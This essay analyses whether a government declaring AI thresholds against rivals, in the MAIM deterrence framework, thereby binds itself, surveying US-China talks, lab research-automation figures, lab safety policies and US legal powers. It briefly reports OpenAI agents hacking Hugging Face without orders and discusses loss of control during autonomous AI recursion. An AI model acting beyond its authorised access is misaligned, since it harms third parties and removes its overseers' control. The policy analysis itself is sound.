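# Declaring AI thresholds against rivals: does the declaring state bind itself?

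## What is a declared AI threshold, and has any government issued one?

A declared AI threshold is a public statement by a government that it will respond, with sabotage or other force if need be, once a rival's AI work passes a stated point. That point can be a capability, such as an AI system able to find hidden nuclear launchers, or a kind of conduct, such as leaving AI research to AI systems with no people involved. The idea borrows from nuclear strategy. The United States, the state best able to issue such a warning today, is also home to the firms nearest to the proposed thresholds, so a warning addressed to Beijing could also describe work under way in California.

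Deterrence means discouraging an act by persuading those considering it that it will fail or leave them worse off. Much of it relies on declaratory policy, which is what a government says publicly about when and how it would respond. Its statements may differ from what it would do, because officials may bluff or have plans they never announce. They may also be deliberately vague, which is known as strategic ambiguity. The usual example is Washington's long refusal to say whether it would fight for Taiwan. A threshold is one element of declaratory policy, and it combines a point that a rival could recognise with a response to crossing it. Calling some kind of AI dangerous is therefore not enough without a stated response, and neither is vowing to defend national interests by every means without saying what would trigger a response.

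### The MAIM proposal

Much of the present debate starts from Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) introduced the term for a standoff in which rival states deter bids for AI dominance by threatening to disrupt each other's projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running the data company Scale AI. The paper is about superintelligence, which it defines as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It models MAIM on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which neither superpower could attack without inviting its own destruction.

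The argument begins with one state trying to reach superintelligence first. If its developers lose control of the system, the AI endangers every country. If the attempt succeeds, the state can speed up all later military invention. It might then locate an enemy's submarines and mobile launchers, or build a missile shield that works, which would make the enemy's nuclear deterrent largely ineffective. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this outcome a strategic monopoly. Because either outcome threatens its survival, a rival has reason to act without knowing which will happen, and it needs to act early because it may no longer be able to after a success.

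So the rival threatens to disable the project before it is finished. The possible measures escalate from spying to covert interference, open cyberattack, physical strikes on the facilities, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think physical strikes would probably be unnecessary, but that no developer could rule out the milder measures. They estimate that building a very large datacentre deep underground would take three to five times as long as an ordinary build and raise the cost to hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still reach it. A state that expects to lose its project has little reason to start.

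On this account the standoff needs no treaty, as long as the states involved all recognise the situation. The three authors still want governments to maintain it by spelling out the escalation ladder, so that nobody misreads a limited act as the start of a war, and by accepting inspections, so that nobody mistakes a datacentre running consumer services for a bid for dominance. They also want governments to agree not to fortify their sites, much as the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty limited missile defences. They say they are describing incentives that states already have, not recommending attacks.

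An important difference between MAIM and nuclear deterrence is what triggers the threat. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate if a rival uses a weapon, so it can keep a large arsenal of its own without contradicting itself. Under MAIM, a state threatens to respond to AI development on a rival's own soil, before any attack, and may well be developing the same thing itself.

The central development here is intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research and development with full autonomy rather than assisting human researchers. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate it with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Copying it 10,000 times would give a state an enormous research staff that never stops working, with each generation of AI designing the next. If this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

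Recursion is central to the argument because it could lead to both of the feared outcomes. It is the most likely route to superintelligence and so to a strategic monopoly, and even a recursion that levels off could leave rivals far behind. The three authors also expect developers to lose control during recursion. Developers cannot test its later stages without running the risk they want to study, and safeguards for today's systems are only partly reliable, so a full-speed attempt would by default end in loss of control. Competition makes this worse, the authors argue, because officials who fear falling behind a rival in AI might accept a risk of 10 percent or more. By comparison, before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set the acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million.

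Other candidates for the threshold are less useful. The authors think "artificial general intelligence" has no clear finish line because AI systems gain abilities unevenly. They prefer to watch three capabilities: advanced cyberattack, expert-level virology, and fully autonomous AI research. They mainly want to keep the first two out of terrorists' hands by controlling chips and model weights (the files that hold a trained system's abilities). They treat loss of control over a recursion as a matter for deterrence between great powers.

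They do not, however, set recursion as a fixed tripwire. They list defining "escalation thresholds" as an open problem, and they offer no test for when heavy AI assistance becomes full autonomy, which labs may approach in small steps. Nor do they want to ban recursion permanently. They object to attempting it alone and in a hurry, and hope it will eventually proceed slowly under multilateral supervision, with a low tolerance for risk and a negotiated sharing of the benefits.

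The United States is the state at risk of sabotage in the leading example from Hendrycks and colleagues. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, proposed a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would not wait quietly for such a project to succeed, and that the project would typically lead to extreme escalation.

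### Threat, promise and rule

A declaration about AI can contain a threat to stop an intelligence recursion if another state begins one, a promise that the declaring state will not begin one, and a rule that no state should. These are easily confused, but a government can issue the threat without the promise or the rule. It can, without contradiction, threaten a rival over something it intends to do itself.

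Promises and rules can also exist without threats. According to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed in 2024 that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons. Each leader thereby promised to follow a rule, but neither said what would happen if the other broke it.

A threat tends to become a rule as well, because the government issuing it has to explain it to allies, to its own public and to the rival. If officials say that a recursion could escape anybody's control, that reason applies to their own laboratories too, and listeners will hear a rule. Once the rule is public, it covers the declaring state's own conduct, and people will treat the state as having made a promise whether or not it meant to. This effect is called self-binding. A state that declares a threshold against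 others becomes answerable to the same threshold in law, in politics or in practice.

A government could avoid setting a general rule by saying only that this particular rival cannot safely hold the technology, though that may persuade fewer listeners.

A declaring state can also end up bound without any explanation from anyone, because a rival can copy its threat. Under MAIM, any state should expect to lose its project if any rival judges the risk unacceptable, so if the declaring state holds back, it does so out of fear. Hendrycks and colleagues put little trust in promises alone. They dismiss a voluntary moratorium because militaries want precisely the hazardous capabilities and no one could verify a halt, and they expect states to renege on treaties that aren't backed by force. Their scheme uses threats to support promises and rules, but they say much less about whether a threat can hold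 for long without a matching promise.

### What governments have said

No government is publicly known to have issued a threat-backed AI threshold. As of early December 2026, neither the United States nor China had publicly named a level of AI capability, or a way of doing AI research, and said it would use sabotage or force against a rival that reached or adopted it. Private warnings may exist. Trump and Xi held a series of meetings in 2026 that produced a dialogue, a communication channel and some loosely worded statements about human control.

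At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, Trump and Xi discussed AI "guardrails". Asked which kind he meant, Trump answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia's chips with Xi* (2026). Beijing soon confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, The Standard reported.

By September, discussion had turned to accidents. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that a group of American and Chinese security experts, whose unofficial dialogue helps inform the official one, urged both governments to prepare for an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network or starting a military cyber operation. Either government might then have minutes to decide whether the other had attacked it. Just before Xi's state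 visit to Washington, American officials proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

The visit produced a version of that, which the White House announced late on 25 September in a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the two countries had established a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and had agreed on a bilateral communication channel for "SI incidents". The White House did not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what notifications each side would give the other. Both governments confirmed the channel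 and said they would also speed up work on military crisis communications, though CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the summit had brought no major breakthroughs.

"Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for artificial intelligence in general, and the leaders agreed to adopt it. An "SI incident" therefore need not involve superhuman AI, and the dialogue's title does not mean that the two governments have agreed to treat superintelligence, as Hendrycks and his co-authors define it, as a threshold.

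One government could use a channel of this kind to warn another, but the channel has no stated trigger for making a call, let alone for a response. The American side also did not want it to grow into something larger. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wrote that dialogue must not drift toward global governance. In the terms set out above, he was refusing general rules. The Chinese record of the talks differs in tone but is no more specific. In *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Xi proposes continuing the dialogue and jointly preventing misuse, and insists that AI stay under human control.

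Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had led the preparatory talks, gave the fullest American account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to share best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". The aim was to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstanding between the two systems. He spoke of "balance and reciprocity" in the overall relationship but proposed no matching limits on AI development, and he warned his audience to have no illusions about the two countries' differences. In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

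Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific summit, and accounts of what they agreed do not quite match. Trump told reporters the next day that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", according to NPR, as quoted in *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). No published text accompanied the remark. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi asked for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for AI to remain always under human control, but it mentions no joint guardrails or military rule. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) described the two leaders' approaches as contrasting, with Trump warning that regulation could hamper innovation.

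Bessent reported something firmer, telling CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. Later in the same interview he said, more narrowly, that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). A small strike by an autonomous weapon would break the first version but might satisfy the second. Even the stronger version is a shared rule of the Biden–Xi type, with a promise on each side and no threat. It also concerns how armies use AI, so a company or ministry that began an intelligence recursion would not breach it.

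The United States acts against China's AI progress through export controls. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas datacentres where Chinese entities can rent computing power. These controls make a rival's work slower and more expensive, but they are incomplete as a warning because they are already in force and do not depend on a Chinese lab reaching a stated point. Bessent presented them while arguing for keeping the American lead, which he called the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

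There is no public threat here, so the term "strategic ambiguity", which implies a recognisable threat with unclear limits, does not fit. The lack of a public threat also weakens one part of the MAIM argument. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that MAIM already described the position of the AI superpowers. That may be true of what each could do to the other's datacentres, but the deterrent effect depends on each side knowing that the other is ready to act, and neither government has publicly said that it is.

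Trump and Xi are due to meet for a fourth time in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami. The tariff truce is among the matters they have left open.

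## How near are American labs to the proposed lines, and could Washington stop them?

Whether a threshold aimed at China would also restrain the United States depends on where American labs stand when Washington declares it. A government could set the threshold at full research automation (the intelligence recursion that most worries Hendrycks and his colleagues) or at something earlier, such as AI leading a given share of a lab's research. It could also choose an amount of computing power for a single training run, an ability to mount cyberattacks without human direction, or a rival's lead of more than a given number of months.

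Most of what outsiders know about research automation comes from the American labs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) describes at length how the company uses its Claude models to build their successors. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) estimates how much of that work Claude leads. OpenAI published *Research acceleration* the same month. Epoch AI, a research institute, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, compare the United States and China. There are fewer figures for Chinese labs, and most are older.

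| Candidate threshold | American labs | Chinese labs |
|---|---|---|
| Full research automation | No lab claims it. OpenAI aims for an automated AI researcher by March 2028 | No lab claims it |
| Share of research led by AI | Anthropic's estimate: 26% in August 2026, under 1% in February | MiniMax's estimate: 30–50% of one research team's workflow, March 2026 |
| Computing power in one training run | Epoch AI's estimate: about 5 × 10²⁶ operations for xAI's Grok 4, July 2025 | Epoch AI's estimate: about 3 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 |
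| Autonomous cyberattack | Anthropic: Claude Mythos Preview found over 10,000 serious software flaws in its first weeks of use, 2026 | Anthropic, November 2025: a group it judged to be Chinese state-sponsored ran most of a spying campaign with Claude |
| Lead over rivals | Epoch AI: seven months on average since 2023 (January 2026). CAISI: about eight months (May 2026) | Behind by the same amounts |

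### How the labs made their figures

The 26 percent is Anthropic's estimate of its own work, based on ratings by its own models. People still supervised the work that Claude led. A model may be a poor judge of who set a project's direction, and nobody outside the company can repeat the estimate without its records. The rise from under 1 percent in six months is harder to dismiss than the level, because a constant rating error would not produce it. If Washington had declared in February that it would act against any rival whose AI led a quarter of its research, an American firm would have crossed that threshold by August, by Anthropic's own estimate.

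A quarter is still far from full automation. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic merged in May, and Anthropic says Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment. It is much weaker at choosing which problems are worth the effort. In one trial, Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap between a poor result and an ideal one in a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

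OpenAI similarly announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* describes the arrangement as a layer of agents working in parallel around human researchers. OpenAI says it is building towards more autonomy, but that rapid recursive self-improvement is not necessarily an outcome it should pursue.

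Anthropic has also let outsiders check part of its account. METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests advanced models, had access between August and October 2026 to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and the researchers who could interpret them. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa 2026) reports that most of the METR team concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. One composite of many benchmarks gave an estimate of 1.9, but other assumptions about the distribution of task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The team subjectively attributed roughly 80 percent of the speed-up to AI.

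In informal polls, Anthropic's staff estimated much larger gains, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if they are right, a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait weeks for a training run. Measures of how much work AI does will rise well before measures of how fast the models improve, so the choice between them could decide whether an American firm has already crossed a threshold.

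A compute threshold would be easier to state, but American firms would cross it first. By Epoch AI's figures, the Grok 4 training run was more than 100 times the size of DeepSeek-V3's, although the two are seven months apart and DeepSeek has released stronger models since. If Washington set the threshold below the largest American runs, its own firms would already be over it when it was announced. If it set the threshold higher, Chinese labs that reach similar abilities with less compute might never cross it.

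The clearest case of autonomous attack also involves an American firm. In 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without orders from OpenAI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes a class action over the attack in which the plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy is no defence. A Chinese threshold worded as "AI that attacks computer systems without human direction" would have covered the incident, even if Chinese officials believed it was an accident.

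### The labs' own thresholds

The three leading American developers have each defined in writing a point at which research automation would call for special measures. Since 2024, under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI has counted as dramatically accelerating research if one year brings as much progress as two average years between 2018 and 2024. That is probably why the conclusions in Anthropic's recent reports depend on whether there has been a twofold speedup.

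In February Anthropic concluded that its models posed little risk of this kind, but it has become less confident since. In May METR (2026) replied that the February report did not adequately support that conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of 16 staff. Anthropic's August report still rated the risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), because its models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. The public version of that report described AI as making research much faster "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. In November METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models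 was low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

Crossing it would not stop Anthropic's work. Until February 2026 the company had promised to pause training if a model outgrew its safeguards. Time magazine reported that month that a rewritten policy had dropped the promise, and that Anthropic would now hold back alone only if it believed that it was leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new policy relies more on regular risk reports and outside review.

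The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches the lower one, "High", when it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, and OpenAI promises tighter security at that point. The upper one, "Critical", is full automation, which OpenAI would recognise either by a superhuman research agent or by progress of one model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. If a model reaches this threshold, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Of the three developers' commitments, this is the closest to what a government would promise if it applied a recursion threshold to itself.

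Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised in September 2025, also distinguishes acceleration from automation. A model reaches the acceleration level once its use has pushed AI progress substantially above historical rates, and the automation level once it can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI algorithms, at a similar cost. Google's response is stronger protection against theft of the model and a written safety case before any large deployment, including inside the company.

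The labs' commitments depend partly on what competitors do. OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, and Google says its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. The one remaining promise to delay in Anthropic's revised policy applies only when the company is ahead. The companies are asking each other for reciprocity, much as a government would ask it of Beijing. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, predicts that if a model technically crossed a threshold in a way that looked harmless, the lab would change the threshold or find some way to ignore the event. He also expects labs to treat an obviously dangerous model as having crossed a threshold even if the wording missed it. If he is right, the written thresholds are a poor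 guide to what labs will do, and Washington could not offer them to China as proof of American restraint.

### Chinese labs and the size of the gap

Chinese developers are interested in the same goal. At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who leads AI work at the technology company Tencent, said the shift to AI systems that learn by themselves was gradual and already under way. He cited an American example, Claude writing most of the code for Anthropic's own coding tool. At the same event, Tang Jie, who founded the Beijing developer Zhipu, warned that the gap with the United States might be widening. Two months later MiniMax, a Shanghai developer, said its M2.7 model had helped improve itself and could handle 30 to 50 percent of one of its research teams' workflow.

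MiniMax's higher figure is not comparable with Anthropic's 26 percent. MiniMax estimated the share of tasks in one team's routine that a model can handle, while Anthropic counted only work that the model led, across all of the company's research and development. Two governments that agreed on a threshold of "half of research" could therefore honestly disagree about which country had reached it.

Chinese labs have made some commitments about thresholds too. Zhipu joined Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI in signing the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit in May 2024. The signatories promised to define the point at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below that point. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, published a risk framework with the consultancy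 Concordia AI that treats uncontrolled autonomous AI research as one of the dangers needing such limits.

The usual estimate is that Chinese models trail American ones by well under a year in general ability. Epoch AI reported in January 2026 that they had lagged the American frontier by seven months on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. In May, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 model about eight months behind. Both estimates compare test scores of models available outside the labs, so they leave out models that a lab keeps for its own research. METR, by contrast, recorded when each unreleased Anthropic model became available to most employees. The American lead may therefore be longer if measured from internal use.

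A lead measured in months means something different if progress speeds up. If American labs now move at twice their earlier pace, as METR thinks Anthropic does, a rival eight months behind is missing about as much progress as a rival sixteen months behind would have been before. Chinese officials who worry about a strategic monopoly would care about the amount of progress, which public leaderboards measure poorly. A threshold defined by a lead is also the only kind that just the United States could breach today. Trump says the country is "leading by a lot" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*), so if he warned that nobody may pull too far ahead, officials in Beijing would think he was describing his own policy.

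### What legal power does Washington have over a training run?

A government can commit its own laboratories and armed forces directly. But the leading American AI developers are private companies, so a president who promised that none of them would begin a recursion would need their consent or the legal power to stop them.

No federal statute gives an agency the power to license or halt an AI training run. The closest Washington has come is a reporting requirement. In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to notify the government of training runs above 10²⁶ operations, using the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets presidents direct industry for national defence. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. His own 2026 order, which focuses on cybersecurity, provides for voluntary government review of advanced models for up to 30 days before public release. Such review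 would do little about a recursion, which would take place inside a lab and might rely on models the company never releases.

The rest of federal policy also suggests that officials lack the power to block risky training. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reported that officials and the largest developers met at the White House in August to try to end confusion about the rules for frontier models. The resulting rulebook was not public, which annoyed smaller labs. The White House has also proposed a national AI framework that would create no new regulatory bodies and would override state laws, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed in November that Congress let the government block risky training, which would make little sense if officials could already do so.

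States have filled some of the gap in federal law. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the state can fine those that don't. The act does not let California stop a training run, but a rival government might still find it useful because it puts companies' stated plans on record.

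A president could try to stop a lab with emergency powers. The Defense Production Act lets him require companies to put defence orders first and lets him allocate scarce resources, so he might reserve so much datacentre capacity for military work that a lab could not finish its training run. But Congress wrote the law to increase industrial production, and no president has used it to stop an AI company from building something. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it for nearly the opposite purpose, to make Anthropic supply Claude to the military without limits the company wanted to keep. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president block transactions in which foreigners have an interest, but it gives him little power over an American company training a model in the United States. The Supreme Court read that law narrowly in February 2026, when it struck down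 Trump's emergency tariffs.

Seizing a lab would be more direct but legally weaker. In 1952 President Truman took over the steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War, and the Supreme Court ruled that he needed authority from Congress. That ruling is still the main limit on a president's power to seize private industry in an emergency. A court might be more lenient if officials could show that a particular run was about to escape control, but they would have to get that evidence from a company with no federal duty to provide it.

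Export controls, the tool Washington uses most against China, can block the sale of chips or the transfer of model weights abroad. They don't stop an American company from training models at home on chips it already owns.

Washington may find it easier to get the companies' consent than a court order, since some are already asking for limits. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in late September that the company was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", and a day earlier it had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. A president might well get a pause by telephoning four or five chief executives, but the companies could end it whenever they liked, and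 Beijing would have no law to cite if they did.

The larger obstacle at present is the President's view. On 29 September, Trump said he would never stifle AI's growth and promised that the government would not limit its development, Rugaber and colleagues reported. As long as that is his policy, the gaps in his legal powers matter less, because he has no plan to use the powers he has.

### The September accord

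Trump made those remarks on the day he signed an agreement with the industry. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) gives its title as "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", with "super intelligence" used in Trump's broad sense. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. Microsoft and Amazon, which also build large models, are not among the six.

The text lists four voluntary steps. According to Rugaber and colleagues, the companies commit to running "robust internal controls", hiring an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and setting up a board committee to review the internal and external auditors' reports. Duball adds that the controls should monitor the "capabilities and alignment" of models, give oversight staff enough authority, and keep models from hacking into other systems. The signatories acknowledge that it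 may make sense to turn the steps into law over time. Several of the companies were already taking some of these steps.

The reported terms set no level of capability or research automation at which a company must slow down or stop. The companies promise to monitor what their models can do, and each decides for itself how to act on the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", but he announced no penalty for breaking it. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as expecting the firms to police each other because their own companies would be at stake if something went wrong. Congress is unlikely to add a penalty soon. Trump opposes federal legislation, Congress is at an impasse, and House Speaker Mike Johnson said that technology had overtaken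 the proposals of the House's own task force.

The accord is a promise by six American companies to the President and the American public, and China is not a party to it. But Trump also signed it. If one of the companies ran an automated research programme that went badly wrong, he could hardly say he had nothing to do with it, even though the accord gives him no means of preventing such a failure.

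Outside audits could help Washington show Beijing where American labs stood, if the auditors were free to publish what they found. METR's experience suggests that they would not be. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) could include the evaluators' main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers go faster. The same objection would apply more strongly to a report written to reassure China, since the evidence that a lab had stopped short of a threshold would include some of the knowledge its lead depends on.

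## Do the reasons given for a threshold, or the law, hold the declarer to it?

Washington has no quick legal way to stop an American lab, so a president who declared a threshold would probably want it to apply only to China. He could name only Chinese labs in the declaration, but he would still have to explain why the conduct was dangerous, and the danger he described might be just as real when an American lab did the same thing.

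Philosophers call the underlying demand universalisability, a term that R. M. Hare made central to his account of moral judgement. Anyone who condemns an act because it has some feature must condemn every other act with that feature, or point to a relevant difference. Governments often ignore this, and how much that hurts them politically is a separate question. But the principle helps to identify which labs a stated reason covers.

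### What each reason covers

Officials might say that an intelligence recursion is dangerous because its developers could lose control of it. This reason also applies to the declaring state, since a system that escaped from a lab in San Francisco would endanger San Francisco as well as Beijing. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) accept this in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of MAIM. They think a state's allies would also be right to worry if it began a recursion, because a loss of control would threaten them too.

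An earlier proposal based on this reason would have bound the declaring states to their own rule. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), called for an international moratorium on frontier AI. He wrote that its signatories, who would already have stopped their own frontier development, should be willing to bomb a rogue datacentre in a country outside the agreement. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) similarly interprets MAIM as a scheme in which each state limits AI development at home and threatens sabotage to make its rival do the same.

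A government could cite loss of control as its reason for a threshold and still claim an exemption on the grounds that its own labs are more careful. *Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, gives some evidence of a difference. DeepSeek's R1 model refuses harmful hacking requests less than half as often as two American models, and agents built on DeepSeek models are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. But these figures measure how easily people can misuse or hijack a model. They do not show that an American lab could control a system that was designing its own successor, and Hendrycks and his original co-authors expect a full-speed attempt at this to end in loss of control by default, whoever makes it. At most, greater care would justify a looser limit for American labs.

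Officials might say instead that a recursion could give one state lasting power over the others. That reason applies to every state that might get there first, and most strongly to whichever is ahead, although each government will tend to leave itself out because it does not fear its own dominance. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers the case in which the United States leads and China is the saboteur. The institute argues that the gap in capabilities matters more than any finish line, and that China would be unlikely to lose its standing if its AI stayed nearly as good as America's.

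On that view, a Chinese lab seven or eight months behind could begin a recursion and only catch up. Washington would be justifying a threshold against China by a danger that US labs posed more acutely. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could expand a country's research effort so much that it would leave its rivals far behind. If they are right, a lead of a few months offers little protection, and the threshold should cover the trailing state too. Nobody has run a recursion, so both positions rest on forecasts.

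The declaring state is completely exempt only if the reason given for its threshold is that the danger lies in the rival's system of government. By that reasoning, the same AI is acceptable in one country and intolerable in the other.

### The act-of-war argument

Hendrycks and his Center for AI Safety colleague Khoja rely mainly on the danger of dominance, the strategic monopoly described in the original MAIM paper. They add that other states could not rely on the leading state's promises, and that Russia, for example, would not trust American assurances of peaceful use. In their view, other states would have to treat a rival's sole possession of superintelligence as an imminent threat to their existence. They conclude that pursuing dominance in this way "can be considered an act of war".

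They also say that most frontier AI companies are planning for a recursion. Their evidence is one remark each from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. Dario Amodei wrote that a temporary lead could become a durable advantage because AI can help make smarter AI, and Sam Altman observed that doing a decade's research in a year or a month would change the rate of progress. Neither remark describes a plan. But the claim looks stronger now than in 2025, because OpenAI has set a date for building an automated AI researcher.

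Most of the companies in question are American, so the two claims together imply that the United States is the country most likely to commit the act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja do not put it that way, but an essay published alongside the original MAIM paper, by the same team, comes close. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, in TIME, urges Washington to make clear that a rival's destabilising AI project "will provoke retaliation". It also predicts that Xi Jinping or Vladimir Putin would respond in a similar way if the United States approached a recursion.

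An executive order that Trump signed in January 2025 commits the United States to sustaining and enhancing its "global AI dominance", so American officials would have difficulty denying that the country seeks dominance. They could explain that the order means commercial and technological leadership, which is far from disarming China. But a government that has been told not to trust assurances about peaceful use is unlikely to trust this explanation either.

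The answer also fails for the more specific trigger that Hendrycks and Khoja propose. They write that disruption would clearly be warranted if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation with full autonomy. An American company that ran such a fleet to make a better coding assistant would engage in the same conduct, whatever its purpose.

Their argument leaves room for an exception, but not simply because a project is American. They object to *unilateral* bids for power, and the original paper allowed for a slow recursion under multilateral supervision. Washington could therefore avoid the objection by sharing control of the project with its rivals, but that would defeat most of the purpose of exempting itself.

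The sharpest criticism came from Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, analysts at the American research organisation RAND, who called threats to sabotage a rival's superintelligence project "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the critics have mistaken self-defence for aggression. They argue that the state seeking total dominance is the one acting unilaterally, and that a rival threatening sabotage is trying to preserve a balance of power.

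The two sides disagree about where aggression begins. The RAND analysts start from the present, when building AI at home is ordinary and attacking another country's datacentres is not. Hendrycks and Khoja start from the point at which one state is about to acquire overwhelming power. Their argument that an attack would then be self-defence works if that point exists and outsiders can recognise it. They concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but predict that norms will change as officials grasp the stakes, pointing out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. If their argument works, a Chinese cyberattack on an American recursion would also count as self-defence.

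In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that there will be such a point. He expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across fields, with many of its advantages taking years to turn into weapons or products. If so, no single moment would offer anyone permanent supremacy, and a government could never use the argument from dominance to decide when to act. He would replace the threat with formal commitments by the United States and China not to pre-empt each other's AI progress, backed by better intelligence and hardened infrastructure. He admits that there is too little trust for promises alone to solve the problem.

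His commitment would restrict only what a state did to its rival's labs, so American companies could go on automating research. Mueller, too, has turned to resilience. *The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making the AI industry robust enough to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. Under these alternatives, Washington would not need to exempt itself, because they set no limit on anyone's AI research.

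In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that if MAIM's premises hold, the United States must either keep racing and risk Chinese strikes or accept a settlement that limits both countries. Neither option includes a threshold that applies only to China.

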